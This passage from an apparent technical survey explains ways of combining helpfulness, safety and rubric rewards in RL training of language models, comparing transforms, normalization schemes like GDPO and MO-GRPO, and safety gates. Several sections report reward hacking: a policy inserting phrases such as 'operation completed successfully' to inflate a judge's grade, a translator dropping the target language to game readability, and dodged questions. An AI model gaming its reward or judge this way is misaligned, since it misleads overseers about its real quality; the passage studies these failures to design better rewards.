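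A policy can also vary its answers. One that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has an average helpfulness of 2.5 and an average safety of 0.37, which beats the clumsy overview. Mixtures like this fill in every dent in the frontier, so the frontier of *average* scores is always concave. If only averages matter, training on a weighted sum loses nothing by excluding the clumsy overview. But this policy would give seven in ten users working instructions for stealing a car, and refusing the other three would not reduce the harm from those answers.

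The weights can't choose the mixture either. At the weights where A and B tie, every mixture of the two has the same total. The KL penalty settles the matter, because the best policy under that penalty has a known form, which Wang and colleagues use in their derivation:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and the clumsy overview equal probability, and we set the helpfulness weight to 1 and the safety weight to 5.62 so that A and B tie. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives A and B 37% each and the overview 26%. With $\beta=0.1$, the overview falls to 1%. The stronger penalty at $\beta=1$ preserves the overview only because it keeps the policy close to the reference model.

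### Adding log-probabilities of being good

Fan and colleagues distinguish the choice of weights from the choice of a function to apply to each score before adding. Wang and colleagues derive such a function from a statement of what training is for:

1. Let $G=1$ mean that a response is good. The aim is a policy that writes what the reference model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y)$. Raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ makes the selection stricter or looser.
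2. Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(u/\beta)$. The two match if $u=\log p(G=1\mid x,y)$.
3. Call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability as $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the subtraction removes the reward model's unknown constant.
4. With several properties, call a response good only if it is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

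$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This is the *log-sigmoid-centered transformation*. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the scores to get the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless.

The function is almost a straight line below the reference and flattens above it. If one response would beat the reference in 99% of comparisons and another in 99.9%, training on the raw reward with $\beta=1$ makes the second about ten times more likely relative to the first. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it. Training on the transformed reward makes the second response 1.01 times more likely relative to the first.

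The flattening also limits how much a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another. In Wang's example, one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the helpfulness reference and a 0.9 probability of beating the harmlessness reference, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their summed log-odds are equal, because each response's odds multiply to 81. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ for the first response and $0.45\times0.99=0.45$ for the second, so at $\beta=1$ the transformed rewards favour the balanced response by 1.8 to 1.

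### Results for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot replies, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a small reward model with 220 million parameters. The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, which they trained with PPO on prompts from the helpfulness set only. They also tried picking the best of up to 191 samples without further training.

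Wang and colleagues compared their transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw rewards, for which they tried nine weights and kept the best. The transformed sum had no weights, but its reference scores similarly affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A lower helpfulness reference is easier to beat, so the helpfulness term flattens sooner and training concentrates on harmlessness. For PPO, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores, because the best raw sum had put slightly more weight on helpfulness.

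A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap at small distances to the logical AND. The gap grew as the policy moved further and training on the raw sum led to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the real quality falls. Policies trained on the transformed sum also had more similar helpfulness and harmlessness scores, whereas the raw sum often produced one high score and one low one.

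The win criterion suits the method because a response must succeed on both properties to win, and a large margin on either earns no extra credit. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so the models may share some errors. The results are good evidence that the transformation produces balanced responses, but weaker evidence that people would prefer them.

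### Testing the independence assumption

Wang and colleagues need to assume independence because separate scores don't show how often two judgments are both true. The assumption concerns the remaining doubt about a single response, so helpful responses can still be more or less harmful than others in general. If the doubts about the two judgments have a common source, the product gives the wrong probability.

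The possible error is easy to bound. If a response has probability $p$ of being helpful and $q$ of being safe, its probability of being both lies between $\max(0,\,p+q-1)$ and $\min(p,q)$, however the two judgments depend on each other. In Wang's example, this probability is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the other, so the balanced response is always more likely to be both helpful and safe.

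The next table gives the same range for the running example. C is the helpfulness reference, so its probability of being helpful is 0.50. The probability of being safe is the classifier's probability, unchanged.

| Response | Helpful | Safe | Both, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: working steps | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.10 |
| B: flat refusal | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
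| C: overview with protective advice | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40–0.50 |

C ranks first however helpfulness and harmlessness depend on each other, but the order of A and B is uncertain. Suppose the classifier's 10% reflects the chance that A's steps don't work. Broken instructions are harmless, but nobody would prefer them to the overview. A would then be safe only when it was useless, so its true probability of being both safe and helpful would be zero, and the refusal should rank above it. The independence assumption fails here, on the kind of prompt where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

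Longer lists of criteria make the problem worse. If a response meets each of ten criteria with a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35, but the true probability that it meets all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If all ten describe the same quality in different words, the true probability is 0.9, and the sum of logarithms penalizes the response ten times for the same doubt. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) combines rubric criteria with a probabilistic graphical model, which can represent dependence between judgments. One method in Shan and Shao's survey keeps the sum but chooses weights that account for correlation between criteria.

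### Transformations from economics

Functions other than the logarithm of a probability also flatten. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes its function from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how much people value an extra unit of a good. Each extra unit adds value, but less than the one before. The added value approaches zero as the amount a person has grows, and rises without limit as that amount approaches zero.

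Their transformation applies to one reward at a time and has a threshold $\tau$ that marks a satisfactory score:

$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the curve flatten faster above the threshold, and at $\gamma=1$ the upper part becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$. Below the threshold, the curve is a straight line with slope $b$, so each extra point adds $b$ however low the score is. The last Inada condition instead requires the gain per point to grow without limit as the score falls.

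Maura-Rivero and colleagues searched over settings and chose $\gamma=1$, $b=2$ and $\tau=0$, which they applied only to harmlessness. With these settings, an improvement just below the threshold counts twice as much as one just above it and ten times as much as one at $r=4$.

The next table shows the GRPO advantages of the three responses under different rules, again without the rubric. The first row adds the helpfulness score to the safety log-odds, and the last row transforms the safety log-odds with the settings just described.

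| Rule | A: working steps | B: flat refusal | C: overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −1.31 | +0.19 | +1.12 |
| Log-sigmoid-centered, with C as reference | −0.20 | −1.11 | +1.31 |
| Inada-inspired, safety only | −1.01 | −0.36 | +1.36 |

C gets the largest advantage under all three rules. The plain sum also makes the refusal more likely. The log-sigmoid rule discourages the refusal much more than the theft instructions, because a logical AND counts a useless answer and a dangerous one as equal failures. The Inada-inspired rule discourages the theft instructions more, because the developer has chosen to penalize low safety more steeply.

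Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with the transformed scores on the same Anthropic data and compared it with a version trained on the plain sum. A language model judged pairs of answers. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties and the transformed version won 75% of the rest, so it won about 34% of all comparisons and lost about 11%. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the untied comparisons, so the improvement in harmlessness did not seem to make it less helpful.

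The steeper penalty may have mattered more than the flattening. With the penalty alone, the model won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, nearly the same average. With the flattening alone, it won 88% on harmlessness but only 7% on helpfulness, and it often dodged questions.

Other results from the same search cast doubt on all these differences. When $\gamma=0$ and $b=1$, the formula reduces to $r-\tau$, which only adds a constant to the reward and should leave the best policy unchanged. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried two such settings on the helpfulness reward. With $\tau=-3$, the model's win rates were 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, the same as the recommended method's. With $\tau=-5$, they were 47% and 57%. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, or the training algorithm may be sensitive to the overall level of the reward. Either way, the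 recommended method's 75% on harmlessness is poor evidence for its particular curve.

### Weighted criteria or one overall rating

With a rubric judge, unlike with separate scorers, the developer can either add up verdicts on the individual criteria or give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Its *explicit* reward is the usual weighted average, the total weight of the criteria a response meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. For the *implicit* reward, the judge sees all the criteria with their importance labels and rates the response from 1 to 10.

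One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential criteria: applying the right formula and recommending a safe first dose. It also has three important criteria, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets everything except the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A terse answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall, but meets no other criteria, scores 0.55. Gunjal and colleagues had told the model that wrote the rubrics that missing an essential criterion makes a response invalid, but a weighted average can't enforce that rule. A judge that gives one overall rating can treat such a response as invalid, but the developer can't check how it weighed the criteria.

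They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and found that the implicit reward gave the strongest results. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret, but brittle and hard to tune. On 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored 23.9% when trained on 1–10 ratings given without a rubric, 31.7% when trained on comparisons with a reference answer, and 35.9% when trained on implicit ratings based on a rubric.

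These models are old by now, but a more recent comparison found a much larger gap. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one overall score reached 47.6, averaged over three runs, while standard rubric training reached 29.5. A judge from another model family, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored the model trained on the overall score above the one given standard rubric training, 21.6 to 14.4, but it scored the untrained model higher than both, at 33.7. Training on an overall rating may therefore harm answers less than training on a sum of criteria, but still not improve them.

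In another HealthBench experiment, Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the weights matter. The model trained without importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) isolates the effect of weighting and grouping the criteria in evaluation rather than training. It changes only those, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, and no scheme gives a consistent improvement.

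A likely reason is that criteria for the same task tend to agree. In the running example, the helpfulness model and the rubric rank the responses in the same order. If they share a total weight of 2 and safety has a weight of 1, C has the highest z-scored sum however the developer splits the 2. Doubling the helpfulness weight changed the winner because it reduced safety's share of the total weight, and safety was the only score that ranked the responses differently. Developers should therefore spend most of their tuning effort on the weights of scorers whose rankings conflict.

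Weighted rubrics are still used. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the Korean company NAVER trained on 10,000 prompts with rubrics written in advance. Another language model wrote the criteria for each conversation, with positive weights for what the best reply should do and negative weights for possible errors.

### A current recipe

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) adds a rubric score to a programmatic check. Its models simulate the computer environments AI agents work in, for example by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the rubric reward is the average grade multiplied by 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25. For some of the data, code also checks the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The developers combine the two "at 9:1", with the rubric as the larger part.

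The developers added the code-based check because the policy learned to raise the judge's score without making its predictions more accurate. It did this by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which don't affect the result of the code-based check. The developers also removed the policy's reasoning before the judge scored the prediction, and instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable.

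The paper doesn't specify whether the 9:1 ratio applies to the two scores of a single prediction. If it does, a prediction with a perfect rubric score that fails the check gets 22.5 points, and one that averages 4 out of 5 and passes gets 20.5. A little over half a grade from the judge would outweigh the check, so the check alone wouldn't stop a policy that had learned to raise its grades through flattery.

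In training, though, the check may have more influence than you would expect from the ratio, because influence also depends on how much the scores vary. If half the predictions pass, the check's scores have a standard deviation of 12.5. Rubric scores that vary by half a grade have a standard deviation of 2.5. After weighting, the standard deviations are 1.25 for the check and 2.25 for the rubric, so the rubric has less than twice the influence of the check.

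The rubric weights its five dimensions equally, so the policy gets no extra reward for improving its weakest one. For the smaller of the two models, that was factuality, which improved the most during training, by 11.3%, but stayed the lowest of the five throughout. If the judge fails to return a valid score, the prediction gets 0, which is lower than the worst valid score of 5.

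## Normalizing several rewards within a group of sampled responses

GRPO adds the scores together before dividing by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't correct for differences in spread between scorers. Several recent methods normalize each score separately before adding. This keeps one scorer from dominating the others, but it can also amplify noise and allow good scores elsewhere to make up for a safety violation.

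### One denominator for all scorers

Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation within each group puts advantages from different prompts on the same scale. Even if the totals for one prompt are ten times as spread out as those for another, both groups' advantages have a standard deviation of 1. This division doesn't put the scorers on the same scale as each other, because it rescales every scorer's contribution within a group by the same factor.

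*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards, this correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the paper's simulation, two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

Dividing the total also hides how far ahead the better response was. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, illustrate this with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages stay the same. With only two responses, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*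 (2026) notes, nothing survives except which one scored higher. (The 0.71 comes from the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$. The population version, used in the running example, gives −1 and +1.)

In a larger group, a response that earns both rewards still gets a bigger advantage than a response in the same group that earns only one. Between prompts, that difference can be lost, because totals of 0, 0, 0 and 1 for one prompt produce the same advantages as totals of 0, 0, 0 and 2 for another.

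A shared denominator can also magnify tiny differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when one reward rises as the other falls, their sum may hardly vary, so the denominator approaches zero. Suppose three responses score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on one reward and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.91 on another. The totals are 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, and GRPO turns this 0.01 difference into advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding each response's two z-scores gives totals within about 0.01 of zero.

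### GDPO step by step

GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. It has three steps:

1. For each prompt, standardize each reward separately over the group of responses. If scorer $k$ gives response $j$ the score $r_{kj}$, the result is $A_{kj}=(r_{kj}-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$.
2. Add the results with weights: $A_j=\sum_k w_k A_{kj}$.
3. Standardize these sums over the whole training batch, which contains many prompts.

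The sums for each prompt already average zero, so the last step only divides every sum in the batch by the same number. This keeps the overall size of the advantages similar however many rewards the developer includes. Without this step, some of Liu's training runs failed to converge.

The next table compares the two orders for a pair of responses, using equal weights and leaving out the batch step.

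| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so all the totals are 1. GRPO gets no training signal from this group, and they write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages would also be zero, because the two sets of z-scores are exact opposites and cancel.

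In the keyless-entry example, the first two steps of GDPO produce the z-score sums worked out earlier: 0.61 for the working steps, −1.91 for the flat refusal and 1.30 for the protective overview. The overview scores highest, but the sums have a standard deviation of only 1.38, compared with 3 if all three scorers had agreed perfectly. GDPO then divides every group's sums by the same batch-wide number, so this prompt gets advantages less than half as large as a prompt on which the scorers agree perfectly. The method therefore trains less strongly on prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

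### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward scored format as 0 or 1, and the other scored the choice of tools and inputs from −3 to 3. They sampled four responses per question and averaged the results over five runs. On a public tool-calling benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 17.88% before training, 30.18% after training with GRPO, and 32.81% after training with GDPO. It formatted 76.33% of its answers correctly with GRPO and 80.66% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

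GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.26% accuracy, but none of its answers had the correct format. This is likely because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's. Standard GRPO enlarges the format differences in groups where all the responses are equally correct, but this version doesn't.

In the mathematics experiments, the model earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit.

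| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made answers on AIME much shorter but less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, so the results support the paper's statement that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" more strongly for length than for accuracy.

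A coding experiment with the 7B model had a similar result. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for keeping correct solutions short, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, made the pass rates nearly equal, but the GDPO model produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

### When one reward is much easier

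In the mathematics runs, the policy learned within about 100 steps to keep its answers short, and correctness dropped at first. Liu and colleagues tried to shift the balance toward correctness by lowering the weight of the length reward. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit. On AIME, the rate clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

The normalization may be part of the explanation. Under GRPO, if all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. The weight on the length term then multiplies both the differences in reward and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same cancellation in training AI agents with an added bonus for each step. Changing the bonus coefficient over a tenfold range did not change the size of the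 advantages in any consistent way, and training collapsed at every setting.

In GDPO the weight doesn't cancel within a group, because GDPO applies it after dividing by the standard deviation. But standardizing penalizes rare failures more heavily, as with the yes-or-no safety verdicts earlier. If $k$ of $n$ responses fail, each failure has a z-score of $-\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$. In a group of 16, a single overlong answer gets −3.87, while eight overlong answers get −1 each. Halving the weight reduces the single failure's penalty to −1.94, which is still nearly twice the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are wrong. This is also consistent with GDPO's better control of length, since it still penalizes violations heavily after they become rare.

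Liu's team got a larger effect by giving the length point only to correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the same change led to 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers. It also made the effect of lowering the length reward's weight more predictable.

### MO-GRPO

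Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the central step of GDPO, adding separately standardized rewards, a few months earlier. Their method has no batch step and uses equal weights. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each one has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever its original units.

The MO-GRPO paper tests its method on translation into Japanese and Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B trained with GRPO raised its readability score by not writing in the target language. In the Chinese task, 68.7% of its outputs were not Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. In comparisons with the untrained model's translations, GPT-4o-mini chose the GRPO model's 33.2% of the time and the MO-GRPO model's 71.7% of the time.

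Normalization had limited the damage from the faulty readability score, but fixing the score closed most of the gap between GRPO and MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese outputs, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

Another test paired a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a score for matching the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the reward model and from 0.42 to 0.44 on length. GRPO raised the reward model score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the best outcome when the rewards conflict. The same thing happens when opposing z-scores cancel, and a developer who wanted better answers would have gained very little from the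 training.

They also measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept those values fixed. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO exploited the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group.

### Continuous rewards and preference models

Yes-or-no rewards often produce equal totals. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores in *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captions. They use three rewards: the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers, and the quality of its language. They prove that if the other responses in a group stay fixed, GRPO gives a caption the same advantage for any set of scores with the same total. A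 correct but clumsy caption can therefore get the same advantage as a fluent but less accurate one.

Counting captions with the same total equally is a weakness only if the total is a poor measure of quality. A developer who has chosen the weights carefully may want this. Normalizing each score before adding them replaces the fixed trade-offs set by those weights with ones that depend on how much each score varies for a given image.

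In Ye's experiment, though, the plain sum did badly. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had these scores on three captioning benchmarks, where higher is better:

| Training | DCScore (correctness and coverage) | CaptionQA (usefulness for answering questions) | CapArena (pairwise preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Normalize, then sum | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Sum, then normalize | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |

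Summing the rewards before normalizing them left the model worse than it was before training. It also shortened the average caption from 131 to 96, while the full method lengthened it to 203. The policy may have learned to avoid mistakes by describing less. Ye and colleagues suspect the same happened in another run, where they removed the length control.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains an image generator on two rewards, one from a Bradley–Terry preference model and one from a yes-or-no checklist. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both scores. The combined run also gained more on the checklist than a run of the same length trained on the checklist alone.

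*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, records four attempts by other developers to normalize rewards separately. None beat a single reward in which correctness controlled the other terms. The book concludes that the extra channels diluted the correctness signal. The evidence is limited, because one attempt was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory, but dilution is a predictable risk when a developer gives five rewards equal spread and cares mainly about one.

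### Noise and lost levels

As in the baking question, standardizing a reward that barely varies within a group can turn noise into full-sized z-scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the estimated update. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it, all else equal. GRPO has this problem when the total reward barely varies, but separate normalization creates it for every scorer whose scores barely vary, even if the other scorers' scores differ clearly between responses.

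*TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If each scorer's rewards were normalized separately this way, tiny differences in safety scores on a harmless prompt would stay small. But the batch standard deviation would also include differences between prompts, which can shrink the useful signal too.

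Both orders also subtract the group mean, so the absolute level of a score is lost. If all 16 responses to a prompt break the safety policy, the update follows the other rewards alone. For a yes-or-no score with a violation probability of $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ responses contains both outcomes is

$$1-(1-p)^N-p^N$$

as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With 16 responses, this is about 15% when 1% of responses are unsafe, and also about 15% when 99% are. A policy that almost always breaks the rules gets safety feedback on no more prompts than one that almost never does.

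### Safety as one channel among several

Song, Wu and colleagues (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026) object to GDPO because it treats a safety violation as one score to add to the rest. They trained a model to talk with a simulated dementia patient, for example to persuade the patient to take medication. Their GDPO baseline had five channels: progress on the task, respectful care, the patient's final state, changes in distress and resistance during the conversation, and safety. Because these were added together, a conversation that achieved its goal by agreeing to an unsafe plan could have a higher total score than a safe one that made less progress.

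An unsafe response can get a positive advantage more easily when violations are more common, because the penalty for each one is smaller. Song and colleagues sampled ten conversations per scenario. If one is unsafe, its safety z-score is −3, and its z-scores on the other four channels must add up to more than 3 to give it a positive advantage. If five are unsafe, each gets −1, and scoring a quarter of a standard deviation above average on every other channel cancels the penalty.

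Their alternative, T²-GRPO, takes safety out of the sum. With $c_i=1$ for an unsafe conversation and 0 for a safe one, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t}=\mathbf 1[c_i=0]\,A^{\mathrm{perf}}_{i,t}-\lambda c_i$$

Here $A^{\mathrm{perf}}_{i,t}$ combines the other scores at turn $t$ of the conversation, and $\lambda$ is 16. Its five scores each lie between −1 and 1, so a safe conversation can't fall below −5, while every unsafe one gets −16. The penalty also doesn't depend on the rest of the group, so if all ten conversations are unsafe, all ten get −16, whereas GDPO's safety channel would give them zero.

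The method replaces the scores with ranks scaled to between −1 and 1, with ties sharing the middle rank. When a single conversation stands out, this penalizes the tied ones less than z-scores would, though Song and colleagues argue that it avoids penalizing them at all. If nine conversations score 0 and one scores 1, their z-scores are −0.33 and +3, and their centred ranks are −0.11 and +1, exactly a third as large. Ranks have another advantage for yes-or-no scores, because in a group of ten containing both outcomes, the gap between a pass and a fail is 1.11 however many fail.

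The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on 200 new scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. Care quality runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Care quality | Conversations with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Adding the veto alone removed most of the remaining violations and reduced care quality only slightly. Ranks and feedback on individual turns account for most of the later gain in quality. These scores come from a language model judging simulated conversations, although caregivers and other experts also preferred T²-GRPO in direct comparisons.

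GDPO allows a larger safety weight, but Song and colleagues did not report a run with one. Ichihara and colleagues had already warned that equal weights are a poor fit when one objective is safety and another is style. A safety weight of 5 would turn the −1 in the half-unsafe group into −5, which is much harder to offset, but it would have no effect in a group where every conversation is unsafe.

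## Multiplying scores and letting one veto another

The safety veto in T²-GRPO is a *gate*, a rule that uses one score to determine whether, or how much, another counts. The next table applies five gates to the keyless-entry example. The helpfulness score $h$ is the rubric score divided by 10, and the safety score $s$ is the classifier's probability. A response counts as safe if $s$ is at least 0.5. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

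| Rule | Reward | A: working steps | B: flat refusal | C: overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $h \cdot s$ | 0.07 (−1.21) | 0.30 (−0.03) | 0.54 (+1.24) |
| Minimum | $\min(h,s)$ | 0.10 (−1.14) | 0.30 (−0.16) | 0.60 (+1.30) |
| Hard threshold | $h$ if safe, otherwise 0 | 0 (−1.22) | 0.30 (0) | 0.60 (+1.22) |
| Fixed penalty | $h$ if safe, otherwise −1 | −1 (−1.39) | 0.30 (+0.48) | 0.60 (+0.91) |
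| Strict priority | $h+2$ if safe, otherwise $h$ | 0.70 (−1.40) | 2.30 (+0.52) | 2.60 (+0.88) |

All five rules score the working steps lower than the refusal. They score each response separately, unlike a limit on the average rate of violations. They differ in how they score the refusal and in what reward the policy can still gain when its response is unsafe.

### What each rule rewards

With the product, an improvement in helpfulness raises the reward in proportion to $s$, and an improvement in safety raises it in proportion to $h$. Raising A's rubric score by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its reward, while raising its safety probability by 0.1 adds 0.07. For C the gains are 0.09 and 0.06. If $s$ is zero, improving helpfulness leaves the reward at zero, but improving safety still raises it. Doubling helpfulness makes up for halving safety, but the reward can never exceed the lower of the two scores.

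The minimum counts only the lower score, so A's reward can rise only if its safety probability does, while C's safety probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.60 without lowering its reward. The rule also equates a rubric score of 6 out of 10 with a 60% chance of being safe, which few developers would intend.

A hard threshold ignores helpfulness below the threshold and differences in safety above it. An unsafe response gains nothing from being slightly less dangerous unless it crosses the line. (Llama 2's developers used a threshold for another purpose, to choose which reward model's score would count.)

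A fixed penalty puts unsafe responses below even a useless safe one. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, gives unsafe answers a fixed negative score and safe ones a helpfulness score. It also scores each search query for safety, because rewarding only the final answer did too little to teach the model to search safely. As with a threshold, making an unsafe answer slightly less dangerous does not raise its score. The size of the penalty also affects how GRPO treats the safe responses. With a penalty of −10 instead of −1, the advantages in the running example become +0.68 for the refusal and +0.74 for the overview, so training encourages both almost equally.

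Strict priority compares responses on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Applied to the raw probabilities, it would rank the refusal above the overview because the refusal's safety probability is higher (0.99 versus 0.90), and the rubric would almost never matter because exact ties are rare. A yes-or-no safety verdict produces many ties, so the rubric then ranks the safe responses, but it also ranks the unsafe ones. If every response to a prompt is unsafe, the policy learns to give the most complete harmful answer. With a hard threshold or a fixed penalty, it would learn nothing from that prompt.

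A weighted sum can imitate strict priority. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions about risky requests that combine text and images. Its reward adds a yes-or-no safety score, a helpfulness score and a small bonus for asking fewer questions, and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. The paper describes the safety term as strictly dominant, which is true only if the safety weight exceeds the largest combined difference the other terms can make. The developers had found that the efficiency term in earlier reward designs discouraged the model from asking questions about risky requests.

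*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another version of strict priority, in which the developer trains for safety first and then for helpfulness. Unless the later stage also scores safety, its reward does not penalize the policy for losing the safe behavior it learned earlier.

### Why a product needs a true zero

Under GRPO, adding a constant to one scorer's outputs doesn't change the advantages computed from a weighted sum, but rescaling those outputs does. If the scores are multiplied instead, grading the rubric out of 10 rather than 1 makes every product ten times larger and leaves the advantages unchanged, but adding a constant to the rubric scores can reverse the ranking of responses.

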